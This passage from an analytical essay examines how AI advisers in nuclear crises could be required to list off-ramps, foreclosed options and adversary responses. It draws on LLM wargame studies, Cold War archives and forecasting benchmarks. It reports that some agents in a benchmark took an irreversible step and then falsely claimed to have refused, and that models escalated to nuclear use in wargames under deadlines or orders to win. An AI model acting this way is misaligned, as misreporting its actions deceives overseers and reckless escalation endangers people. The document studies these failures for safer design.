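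The other problem is that every country in the game received the same instruction. Part of the improvement may have come from each of the eight countries facing calmer neighbours. A government can impose the requirement on its own adviser but not on its adversary's. GPT-5.2's defeats in Payne's games show that a player can lose when it is the only one showing restraint. A fairer test would give the instruction to one country and record both its escalation score and how well it did.

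The result also comes from a single small model, and larger ones might respond more or less strongly. But an extra instruction of fewer than 50 words greatly changed the model's choices, which is encouraging for an off-ramp requirement that works similarly.

### Training texts or orders to win

Researchers disagree about why models escalate in these games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it to the text the models were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war early or accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while their officials keep their doubts private.

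League and Dawson found that models did not escalate in most crisis games, which suggests that training texts do not fully explain when models escalate. They ran a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found off-ramps, without any demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

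They suspect that the goal made the difference, but they ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have proved it. Unlike Payne's game, theirs had no menu and, at first, no assigned goals. The third version kept the free-form moves and still ended in nuclear use, so free-form moves alone do not seem to prevent escalation. Nobody has yet shown whether a menu makes escalation worse.

The two explanations are compatible. An order to win may give a model a reason to use force, and its training texts may contain far more ways to threaten a rival than to settle with one. Later training matters too. The most violent model in the experiment by Rivera and colleagues was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback. It was presumably trained on much the same texts as GPT-4, but it launched nuclear strikes a third as often as it sent messages. Payne suspects that training on human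 feedback gave GPT-5.2 its usual restraint, which a deadline could then overcome.

Escalation may also come from the referee. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists "escalation-through-adjudication" among the ways wargames run by models can fail. When a model decides what happens after each move, it can make the simulated world more dangerous than the players' actions justify. In the design by Rivera and colleagues, for example, the model that described each day's results could have presented a routine exercise as a provocation. Payne's game avoided this particular problem by using a fixed formula.

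League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate some of these causes. It would use one version of one model in one scenario, and vary only whether the players have a menu and whether the game assigns their goals. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. But no number of runs will reveal a bias that the model shows every time, so researchers would also need to compare the model's behavior with that of other models and people.

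The third version of their game is the most relevant to an AI adviser, because officials almost always say what they want when they ask for advice. In the freighter example, the government wants to keep the missiles off the island, so it is in effect telling the adviser to resolve the dispute on the government's terms. If goals like this lead models to choose force, the peaceful results from the first two versions offer little reassurance.

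League and Dawson also noticed that models may repeat history instead of responding to the current situation. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. An AI adviser that did the same might propose mutual missile withdrawals in every crisis that resembled the Cuban Missile Crisis, even if the rival had no interest in such a deal.

### Asking the same question five times

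The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark by Jensen and colleagues resembles advising more closely than these wargames do. Each question describes a situation and asks the model to recommend one course of action for a named state, with no opponent and no territory to win. Eight models answered every question five times, with the options in random order.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "no escalation" in 58% of its answers to the crisis questions, more often than any other model. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. GPT-5.2 was also tested in Payne's study, where it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. The rates are not directly comparable, because a long game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons, but the contrast suggests that the design of Payne's game explains much of how the models behaved in it.

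The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini. That figure may overstate the instability, because a model that gives its usual answer 85% of the time will give it five times in a row only about 44% of the time (0.85^5). More worryingly, on 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. On 11%, it recommended both "no escalation" and a nuclear option.

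An official who asks once could therefore get the peaceful recommendation or the nuclear one by chance. This is a good argument for the requirement, because the official would then see a de-escalatory option on every run, even if its ranking changed. The official could also ask several times and see how much the recommendations vary.

Jensen and colleagues checked whether their fixed choices had left out answers the models would otherwise have given. They repeated 17 questions with an added choice, "None of the above", and asked any model that picked it to describe what it would do instead. The models picked it in 40 of 136 answers.

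On arms control, where the original choices were to cooperate or not, the models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. So models can propose a deal that isn't among the listed options. But on the crisis questions, they rejected the listed options in only 12 of 64 answers, and none of those 12 proposed a conditional deal. Most combined several measures, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

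This check used only eight crisis questions, and the availability of "no escalation" may have made the models less likely to propose another option. But it suggests that an adviser will not reliably propose a bargain in a crisis unless instructed to, and requiring an off-ramp would supply that instruction.

### Listing an exit and recommending it

Payne's models had a ceasefire proposal among their options on every turn and never chose it. Listing a peaceful option is not enough to make a model recommend it. A model needs to know what could end the crisis to list such an option, but to recommend it, the model must also judge that it serves the user's goal better than force does. That judgment depends heavily on how the user describes the goal.

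Suppose, using invented numbers, that boarding the freighter has a 90% chance of stopping the missiles and a 15% chance of a gunfight, while following it to a port inspection has a 60% chance of stopping them and almost no chance of a gunfight. An adviser told only to stop the missiles will recommend boarding, because it is more likely to stop them. If the official adds that a gunfight would be three times as bad as stopping the missiles would be good, boarding is worth 0.90 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 and following the ship is worth about 0.60. The adviser should then recommend following the ship, although it would have listed both options in either case.

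The requirement leaves the AI adviser to rank the options, so officials should tell it how much they want to avoid a war as well as what they want to achieve. Otherwise it may rank the de-escalatory option last every time.

It may also matter whether the adviser drafts the off-ramp before or after its recommendation. Elbaum and Panter had their model write about de-escalation before it chose its actions, and its choices changed. An adviser that first decided to board the ship and then added an off-ramp to satisfy the rule might get none of that benefit. It might also write only a token off-ramp, since a good one would cast doubt on the recommendation it had already made. Nobody seems to have compared the two orders directly, but requiring the adviser to draft the off-ramp first would take almost no extra effort.

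These experiments also barely test the quality of the off-ramps. They mostly record which actions the models chose, and none had diplomats judge whether a rival leader could notice, believe and accept the off-ramp a model proposed. Payne also expected newer versions to soon replace the models he tested, and there appear to be no published tests of how the latest models handle off-ramps.

In a better test, researchers would give current models the freighter case and ask for a full recommendation. They would vary the stated goal and whether the model drafts the off-ramp before or after it chooses an action. Former diplomats would then rate the off-ramps without knowing which version produced them. If the off-ramps were good but the models rarely recommended them, officials would need to rewrite the goals they give the models. If the off-ramps were poor, the models would need better information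 about the rival, or someone who knows the rival's leaders would have to write the off-ramps.

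## Stating which options an action forecloses

An off-ramp that is open this morning may be closed by tonight because of something the government did at noon. Foreclosure, the loss of an option or a sharp rise in its cost, comes in degrees, as the freighter example shows:

| Degree | What boarding the freighter does |
|---|---|
| Impossible afterwards | The government can no longer pretend that it never noticed the cargo. |
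| Possible at a higher price | It can still let the ship go, but that will now look like a retreat. |
| Possible only for a limited time | It can search the hold until the rival's escort arrives. |

The cause of the loss also matters to the official because it determines who could restore the option. If the ship has docked and unloaded, the loss is physical, and nobody can search it at sea. If the president has sworn on television that no missile will land, the loss is political, and a president willing to take the embarrassment can reverse it. Peaceful steps can foreclose options too. If the government has signed an agreement that leaves all searches to a neutral state, the loss is legal, and the other signatories would have to release the government from that commitment.

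The adviser should also list the options an action would take away from the adversary. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon objected to a public warning because it might force the Soviets to declare that they would retaliate. He thought a quick strike might leave them a chance to back off (transcript in JFK Library, *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962*, 1996). Dillon was probably too hopeful about the strike, but he was considering which of Khrushchev's choices an American announcement would remove. An adviser that doesn't consider this can contradict itself, for example by proposing to expose the cargo on television and then listing a quiet return home as the off-ramp.

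### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists worked out in the 1970s how to value an option that someone may never use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness before anyone knows how much it is worth preserved. Development is permanent, while preservation leaves both choices open. If people will learn more later, preservation has an extra value that a calculation based only on today's knowledge leaves out.

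Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk. The OECD lists three conditions for the extra value of keeping options open: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. A government that will learn nothing new by next week does not gain this value by waiting until then.

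Suppose a government has found missile sites on an island. In this example, with invented numbers, a strike now is worth −60. A blockade either brings a settlement worth 0 or fails and is followed by a strike worth −70, because the other side has had time to prepare. If *p* is the chance of a settlement, blockading first is worth −70(1 − *p*).

| Chance of settlement | Strike now | Blockade first |
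|---|---|---|
| 50% | −60 | −35 |
| 10% | −60 | −63 |

The two plans are equal when 70(1 − *p*) = 60, which gives *p* = 1/7, or about 14%. Above that, the government should blockade first. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives a similar rule that businesses should invest only when delay would cost more than the information it brings is worth. Here delay makes a strike worse by 10 (−70 instead of −60) but brings a chance *p* of avoiding it. The parallel isn't exact, because a blockade also puts pressure on the rival and so may cause the settlement the government is waiting for.

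Much of the blockade's value comes from keeping the strike available. Suppose the government could not strike later and, without a settlement, would have to live with the missiles, an outcome worth −100. At a 30% chance of settlement, the blockade would then be worth −70, and striking now would be better. If the government can still strike later, the blockade is worth −49 and is the better choice. The chance of settlement at which the blockade and an immediate strike are equally good falls from 40% to 14%.

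A planner who prepares only for the most likely response would make the wrong choice. If the chance of a settlement is 30%, the most likely result is no settlement, so the planner would value the blockade at −70 and strike at once.

Later economists found that the case for flexibility applies less generally when the choice is how much to do rather than whether to do it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that this case holds more widely than most had recognised, though not always. A first air strike is close to a yes-or-no choice, so the exceptions probably matter little here.

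### The quarantine of 1962

Kennedy's quarantine left his next move open. He told the National Security Council on October 20 that if the blockade began on Sunday, he would know by Monday or Tuesday whether work on the missile sites had stopped, and could then choose what to do next. The blockade also suited people who disagreed about what should follow it. In the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*, a general reports that officials were considering a blockade followed by an air strike three days later, or a blockade followed by negotiations.

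The strike stayed available throughout. Six days later, a planning group under Walt Rostow still wanted it ready "on an emergency basis" while diplomats looked for whatever "face-savers" they could give the Soviets, according to the State Department's *Rough notes of Rostow committee meeting, October 26*.

Kennedy could lift the quarantine at any time, which made it a fairly reversible first step, but he could not take back the speech that announced it. The speech ended any chance of settling the crisis in secret, and it denied the air force the complete surprise that General Taylor had wanted.

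Waiting also had a drawback, because it gave the Soviets time to prepare. On October 20, analysts told Kennedy that the Soviets had 16 working medium-range missiles and could fire them about 18 hours after deciding to. By October 28, all 24 launchers were ready and the crews needed only six to eight hours to fire, according to the State Department's *Supplement 8 to Joint Evaluation* (1962). Soviet troops had also brought in anti-aircraft guns, dug trenches, dispersed their forces and, as Taylor had warned, improved their camouflage.

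Cline told the head of the CIA in *Memorandum from Cline to McCone, November 3* that none of the sites for longer-range missiles was working before the Soviets withdrew.

In the worked example, the worse a later strike would be, the higher the chance of a settlement must be to justify the blockade. If the later strike is worth −90 instead of −70, that chance must be at least one in three, and at −120 it must be at least even. An adviser should therefore redo the estimate as the other side prepares.

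It is sometimes hard to tell whether an option is still open. On October 16 McNamara insisted that any air strike must come before the sites were operational, since afterwards nobody could promise to destroy the missiles before the Soviets launched them. Rusk replied that launching them would mean general nuclear war, so Moscow would be deciding much more than whether to save the missiles from an air raid. McNamara answered that nobody knew how firmly Moscow controlled the warheads. By McNamara's test, it was already too late for a strike when the quarantine began, but the test depended on a view of Soviet command that Rusk did not share. An adviser that lists a strike as foreclosed should state what it assumes about Soviet command.

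The duty must therefore cover inaction. An adviser that listed only the options lost by acting would make delay look harmless, and the requirement would push officials towards waiting even when waiting was dangerous. In the freighter case, the adviser should add, "If we do nothing until tomorrow night, we can no longer stop the cargo at sea."

### The timetables of 1914

Germany had much less choice in the crisis of July 1914. Its war plan assumed that it could mobilise faster than Russia, so Germany would leave few troops in the east and defeat France first. Each day of Russian preparation reduced that advantage. Moltke (1914), the chief of the general staff, was describing an option that would soon expire when he warned the German chancellor on July 29, in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, that the military situation was becoming "less and less favorable by the day".

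On August 1, 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II asked whether Germany could fight Russia alone. Moltke refused, saying that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised" and that an army sent east would arrive as a disorganised mob without supplies. He was presenting an option with very serious drawbacks as an impossible one. HistoryNet's account of the exchange adds that he did not mention an existing plan for an attack in the east. The staff had stopped updating that plan in 1913, so Germany had given up much of this option in peacetime, when few people outside the army would have noticed.

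Historians dispute how far such timetables caused the war. Barbara Tuchman wrote that the leaders tried to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues debate that view in *New Light on 1914?* (2017). Marc Trachtenberg largely accepts that Russia's general mobilisation cut short talks that might have succeeded, but he points out that governments became interested in talks only because military preparations had made war look likely. The German chancellor, for instance, pressed Austria to negotiate only after he learned that Russia had partly mobilised. Dale Copeland thinks Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia, which would make the exact order of mobilisations a distraction.

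If Copeland is right, a list of foreclosed options would not have prevented the war, because the German leaders did not want the options they were losing. On Trachtenberg's account it might have helped, particularly if the Russian ministers had seen one before they approved their first secret preparations on July 24 and 25. Trachtenberg also observes that people like to blame timetables for the war because doing so excuses the politicians. Officials should be wary for the same reason when an adviser tells them that they have no choice. The adviser should have to say whether the alternative is impossible or only has serious drawbacks, and identify the source of that claim.

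### How a model could write the list

A model asked simply "What does this foreclose?" will probably name whatever comes to mind first. A fixed series of questions should work better:

1. What could each government do today?
2. Which of those options would the recommended action remove, make dearer or put on a deadline?
3. Which of them would a day's delay remove?
4. What would it take to get each one back, and who would have to agree?

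Safety engineers already work this way. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they identify the losses they fear, then the hazards that could lead to those losses, then the control actions that could cause those hazards. They also ask what happens if the operator omits each action or takes it too late, so the analysis covers inaction. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that models can complete such tasks with high accuracy. But engineers can start from a diagram of the system, and no such diagram exists for a crisis.

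Listing the options an action forecloses may also change the recommendation. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on problems such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments. Spelling out what an answer had to contain produced many more fully correct answers and sometimes changed what the model decided to do.

When the adviser leaves out a foreclosed option, it will mostly be because it never thought of that option. If it never thinks of sending the rival a private message, it cannot report that an action would rule the message out. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes a related limit in decision software, where a solver can choose only among listed moves and only the language model can invent a new one.

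Models may also fail to notice when gathering information closes off an option. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) recognise that reading something can make a change they need impossible. Earlier tests treated an unnecessary read as a wasted step at worst. Kennedy's advisers faced a similar problem on October 20, when they put off low-level photographic flights over Cuba, presumably because the flights would have shown the Soviets what Washington knew.

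Models show other signs of handling irreversible steps badly. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should not act, and the best of 17 models scored 59.5%. Some agents took an irreversible step and then claimed to have refused. A model that only gives advice doesn't take such steps itself, but one with this weakness may well overlook them in a plan.

If an AI adviser lists forty foreclosed options to avoid omitting any, officials could miss the one that matters. A limit of perhaps three would help, with each entry stating how fully the action closes the option, why, and any deadline. An option should count only if a sensible official might have chosen it. The adviser also shouldn't treat every loss as a mark against the action, since governments sometimes give up options on purpose to make a threat credible.

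### Can a formula measure the loss?

AI safety researchers tried to put a number on lost options well before language models became advisers. They wanted to stop an agent from doing incidental damage, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty based on how many situations the agent can no longer reach:

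*loss = average over all situations s of max(R₀(s) − R₁(s), 0)*

Here R₁(s) is how easily the agent can reach situation *s* after its action, on a scale from 0 to 1, and R₀(s) is how easily it could have reached it after doing nothing. In one test on a small grid, an agent without the penalty pushed a box into a corner, where it got stuck permanently. With the penalty, the agent took a slightly longer route and kept the box movable.

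Suppose a government can still reach five outcomes: a private settlement, a public settlement, a blockade, a surprise strike, or living with the missiles. Announcing a blockade rules out the private settlement and the surprise strike, so the average loss is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.4. The formula weights those two outcomes equally, which few officials would accept. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest learning weights from human feedback.

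Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a related measure, attainable utility, which uses goals instead of situations. It scores an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve each goal. This is closer to what an official wants to know, but it counts gains as well as losses, so moving ships nearer to create a new option would raise the score.

Both measures work best in the tests when they compare an action with doing nothing, but that comparison leaves out what is lost by waiting. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in it counts as no loss. In Cuba, the formula would likewise count waiting as no loss by definition, however quickly the chance of a successful strike was disappearing.

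Comparing the options left after each action with those open today would fix this. Krakovna and colleagues reject that comparison for agents because it rewards interference. In another test, it led the agent to take a dish off a sushi conveyor belt before a diner could eat it. The objection is weaker for an adviser that only lists the options each action forecloses, as long as developers do not reward it for short lists.

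Researchers have since moved from gridworlds to working software. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces this work through methods that use the order of events to learn which actions are reversible, and then to guards that block an agent's hard-to-reverse steps. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility to language-model agents by replacing the goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) uses Arrow and Fisher's concept of option value to decide when an agent should keep a route back to its original sources.

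*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility. An action counts as fully reversible only if the agent has a record of the earlier state, can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Almost nothing a government does openly in a crisis would meet this standard, because the rival is watching, so a yes-or-no label for full reversibility would tell an official very little.

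Even for software, the ratings are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 148 draft ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and 75 of the final ratings matched the draft while 67 were higher. Some of the differences depended on who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders had seen the change. Those judgments are much harder when the outsider is a hostile government that is also trying to change which options remain. The useful part of this work for a crisis adviser is therefore the questions behind the formulas: what the action is compared with, who loses each option, and how much that option matters. Answers in words, such as "we lose the private settlement", are more useful to an official than a score of 0.4 because the official can dispute them.

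## Stating how the adversary is expected to respond

The fourth duty requires the AI adviser to forecast the rival's reaction, which partly determines whether boarding the freighter rules out a quiet settlement. The earlier one-line forecast for the boarding gave a 60% chance of a protest and an escort for the next ship, a 25% chance that the crew submits, and a 15% chance of shots at the boarding party. An official would need more than that before acting on it.

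### What the forecast should contain

A usable forecast has four parts. For the boarding, with invented details, they might read:

1. Likely responses: the three above, with probabilities that add up to 100%.
2. Worst plausible response: "After the shots, the rival fires missiles at our nearest base. We put this at 3%, as part of the 15%."
3. How the rival will read the action: "We mean an inspection. They may see the start of an invasion, because we practised landings near the island last month."
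4. What would change the forecast: "If an escort has already left port, the chance of shots rises to 30%."

The second part needs a probability cut-off, because a model can connect almost any action to nuclear war through a long enough chain of events. A government might ask for every ruinous outcome with a probability of at least 1%, and set a lower cut-off for outcomes that involve nuclear use. The third part matters because the rival will respond to what it thinks is happening, whatever the government intends. Staff can use the fourth to know what to watch for and when the forecast is out of date.

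The adviser should also forecast how the adversary would respond to the milder option and to doing nothing. A 15% risk of shots being fired is hard to judge without knowing the risk of following the ship to port instead.

### Why the most likely response is not enough

Suppose a threat to sink a freighter has an 80% chance of making a rival comply and a 20% chance of provoking a ruinous reply. An adviser that reports only the most likely response will predict compliance and be right four times out of five, but its advice will still be bad because it omits the risk of a ruinous reply.

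If compliance is worth +10, the ruinous reply −100, and following the ship 0, then the threat is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the official should follow the ship. The threat is better only if the chance of the ruinous reply is below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Experience can also mislead. If a government makes three such threats in separate crises, there is a 51% chance that all three succeed (0.8³). Officials who remember three successes may decide that the warnings were exaggerated.

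### The September estimate

Before the Cuban missile crisis, US intelligence agencies misjudged what the Soviet Union would do. On September 19, 1962, after the first medium-range missiles had already reached Cuba, the agencies approved SNIE 85-3-62, a special national intelligence estimate. In the published excerpt, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), analysts concluded that the Soviet Union was arming Cuba mainly to protect Castro's government. They saw that medium-range missiles there would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but they thought a submarine base more likely and judged either one "incompatible with Soviet practice to date".

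The analysts thought missiles were unlikely mainly because Moscow would risk American intervention. A summary cabled the day before the estimate, *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, gives this reason and says missiles were unlikely "unless there is a radical change in Soviet policy". The estimate's conclusions list no evidence that would have revealed such a change. John McCone, the head of the CIA, had suspected missiles because the Soviets were installing anti-aircraft weapons that could keep spy planes away. The Office of the Historian's *October 1962* names him as the exception to the intelligence failure.

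Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimates, later defended this one by arguing that his analysts had judged the risk correctly and Khrushchev had not. His defense has some merit, since Khrushchev did have to remove the missiles. But policymakers wanted to know what Khrushchev would do, and a forecast of his actions has to allow for his mistakes.

### Mirror-imaging

Analysts call this kind of error mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an opponent reasons as you do. The September analysts wrote that the Soviets "evidently recognize" that an offensive base might provoke an American attack, which was how the risk looked from Washington. In a later staff study, the CIA (1964) examined why Khrushchev had thought his conduct rational. It found that until at least September he had expected the United States "very probably" to acquiesce. He may have been mirror-imaging too,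 since he had put up with American missiles in Turkey.

Political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) why such errors are hard to avoid. A government that knows its own aims are defensive tends to assume that its rival knows this too. If the rival reacts with alarm, the government mistakes the alarm for aggression and responds in kind. Jervis also observed that officials struggle to see that an issue vital to them may matter much less to someone else.

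The September estimate, for example, described an American attempt to overthrow Castro as something that the Cubans and Soviets "conceive to be a danger". The Kennedy administration was in fact running covert operations against him, under the name Operation Mongoose, so the Cubans had good reason to see a danger.

The analysts failed partly because of mirror-imaging and partly because they relied on the Soviet record, which contained no comparable deployment that they knew of. Past behaviour is usually a sensible place to start, and an AI adviser would probably start there too. It may also slip into mirror-imaging if an official asks for the rival's "rational" response, because it could supply whatever its user or the writers of its training texts would consider rational. Officials would do better to have it first write down what the rival's leaders know, what they fear and what they think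 the government is trying to do.

### The October estimates

After the U-2 found the missiles in Cuba, McCone asked the agencies to forecast the effects of three courses of action. His request, *Memorandum by McCone, October 18*, listed accepting the missiles, blockading the island, and using force, from a strike on the missile sites to an invasion. He wanted answers the next morning. Such forecasts were already routine. A year earlier the agencies had produced *Probable Communist Reactions to Certain US Actions in South Vietnam* (1961).

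The analysts finished SNIE 11-18-62 on October 19 and a fuller version, SNIE 11-19-62, on October 20. Both are in the CIA's *Part II Crisis October 16 28 Documents 46 107*. They added a private warning to McCone's list:

| American action | Soviet response forecast on October 20 |
|---|---|
| Accept the missiles | Moscow continues the build-up and probably presses harder elsewhere, for example in Berlin. |
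| Warn Khrushchev and demand withdrawal | He does not stop. He proposes talks about all foreign bases. |
| Blockade Cuba | Moscow campaigns against it at the United Nations. It might risk violent encounters at the line but would not use major force, at least at first. At some stage it probably harasses traffic to Berlin. |
| Attack Cuba | A forceful reply is more likely than under a blockade, most likely in Berlin. Moscow almost certainly does not choose general war. |

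This comes close to what the fourth duty requires. The analysts gave no percentages, but they compared several actions, considered how each would look to Moscow, and included a worst case in which the Soviets "again miscalculate" and a chain of reactions leads to general war.

The analysts' blockade forecast was mostly right. Soviet ships did not force the line. In *The Crisis USSR/Cuba* (October 28, 1962), the CIA reported no significant movement of major Soviet forces and described the troops in forward areas as in "precautionary defensive readiness". The expected trouble in Berlin never came. The analysts partly anticipated Khrushchev's demand about Turkey by predicting that he would raise the subject of foreign bases.

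The analysts wrongly predicted that Khrushchev would not agree to withdraw the missiles. They thought a public withdrawal would damage Moscow's relations with Castro and cast doubt on its other commitments. In *Memorandum from Acting Director of the Office of National Estimates Smith to McCone, October 22*, Smith wrote, "We do not believe that they will promise to withdraw the missiles". Six days later, Khrushchev promised to withdraw them. But Smith was forecasting the response to Kennedy's speech and the quarantine. Kennedy had not yet offered a no-invasion pledge, and nobody had asked the analysts how Khrushchev would respond to one. An adviser that forecasts the response to a threat should also forecast the response to the same threat with an off-ramp attached.

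Nobody can check the forecast of how Moscow would respond to an attack, because Kennedy did not attack. Its most worrying judgment was that a fast, full invasion would be somewhat less likely than a limited strike to make Moscow retaliate outside Cuba. The analysts admitted that they could not be very sure of this, and they did not know about the short-range nuclear weapons on the island. According to Teaching American History's *Soviet Reactions to Certain U.S. Courses of Action on Cuba*, the Soviet commander there had authority to use nuclear weapons to defend his forces. That is disputed, and during the crisis Moscow ordered him not to fire them without its approval. Either way, the forecast left out the most dangerous local response, which was the use of those weapons against an American attack.

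### How a caveat disappeared

The analysts had written that Soviet ships "might risk violent encounters" at the blockade line. On the day they finished their estimate, McNamara used it to argue for the blockade. According to the National Security Council's *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (1962), he told Kennedy that the analysts expected the Russians not to use force to push their ships through. He added that Charles Bohlen, another former ambassador to Moscow, expected only political measures at the United Nations. The minute-taker may have shortened what McNamara said, but the surviving record of his argument omits the less likely and more dangerous response.

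A numerical probability might have survived better than the word "might". Kent had discovered how loose such words were after his office wrote in 1951 of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When he asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In the freighter example, an official should reject the threat at either figure, but with other stakes the two figures would call for opposite decisions. Two officials could then approve the same sentence with very different odds in mind.

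### Scoring a forecast

Numbers also let someone check the forecaster's record. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (*o* − *p*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
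|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

One event proves little about who forecasts better. If the rival does shoot, the forecaster who put the chance at 60% looks much better than the one who put it at 20%, even if the true chance was 20%. Over many cases with that true chance, a 20% forecast averages a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, while a 60% forecast averages 0.32 and a 0% forecast 0.20 (lower is better). A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting an honest belief, and does worse by exaggerating a danger or rounding it down to zero.

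### How well AI systems forecast world events

In 2025, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, still predicted better than the best AI model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 on its ForecastBench test, where lower is better, and that the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

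Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, so improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute lists the same limitation among its own caveats. A live contest avoids this problem. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus by 0.26 points a question. That margin is down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and is far too small to be statistically significant. The best AI systems are therefore now roughly as good as the best people on ordinary questions.

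On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or machine, had reliably beaten that price. A crisis adviser predicting how an adversary would respond to a secret plan to board a ship would have no such price to use, because no market would exist on the question.

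A rival's response is also a harder subject to predict. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested models on this year's war with Iran, which began after the models' training ended. At 11 points between February 27 and March 6, the researchers gave the models only the news available at the time and asked them 42 questions about what would follow. The models often reasoned from incentives and material limits rather than political rhetoric. They were most reliable on economics and logistics, and less consistent on political signals, unstable leadership and situations with many actors. A rival's reaction to a boarding falls mostly among the topics on which they were less consistent. The models' forecasts also shifted from quick containment towards a longer war as the news came in.

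### Forecasting the effect of one's own action

An official wants to know what will happen if the government acts, but most forecasting tests don't include such conditional questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on them about a year earlier and that the models did significantly worse. The experts Alexander interviewed expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind superforecasters.

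Even a correct "if" forecast can mislead. Navies tend to board ships when relations are already bad, so boardings and shootings often occur together whether or not one causes the other. The official needs to know what difference this boarding would make in this crisis.

We can't measure that difference from history, which happens only once, but we can run a simulation many times. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) paused simulated worlds, showed 24 models a report on each, and replayed each world about 1,000 times to find the true probabilities. In a simulated epidemic, the models had to forecast how many infections would follow a vaccination campaign. All 23 models with complete answers did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. However, a government's response to a boarding doesn't follow fairly regular rules the way an epidemic does.

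Lee and colleagues tested models on a strategy game with five competing civilisations, which is closer to politics. When the models learned a new fact that mattered, they revised their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but by the wrong amount. Forecasts from a simple average of other games, which ignored the new fact, were more accurate than every model's. An adviser may therefore be right that an escort leaving port makes shots more likely, but wrong to put the chance at 30%.

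### Asking a model to play the rival's leader

Another way to forecast a response is to have a model play the rival leader. Lamparth and colleagues tested something similar in *Human vs. Machine*, a 2024 wargame study with national security experts. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', with significant differences in particular actions. But descriptions of the people the models were playing had little effect on the models' choices. Making the players pacifists or aggressive sociopaths produced no significant difference, and the simulated discussions had what they called a "farcical harmony".

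Later models take on a character more readily, at least in how they write. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) describes a test on 145,090 posts and comments by models with assigned personas. A simple classifier that looked only at the wording picked the right persona out of 43 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% by chance. The personas were general characters, not heads of government. Sounding like a leader is also much easier than deciding as the leader would, so a model could reproduce a leader's phrasing perfectly and still misjudge what the leader would fight over.

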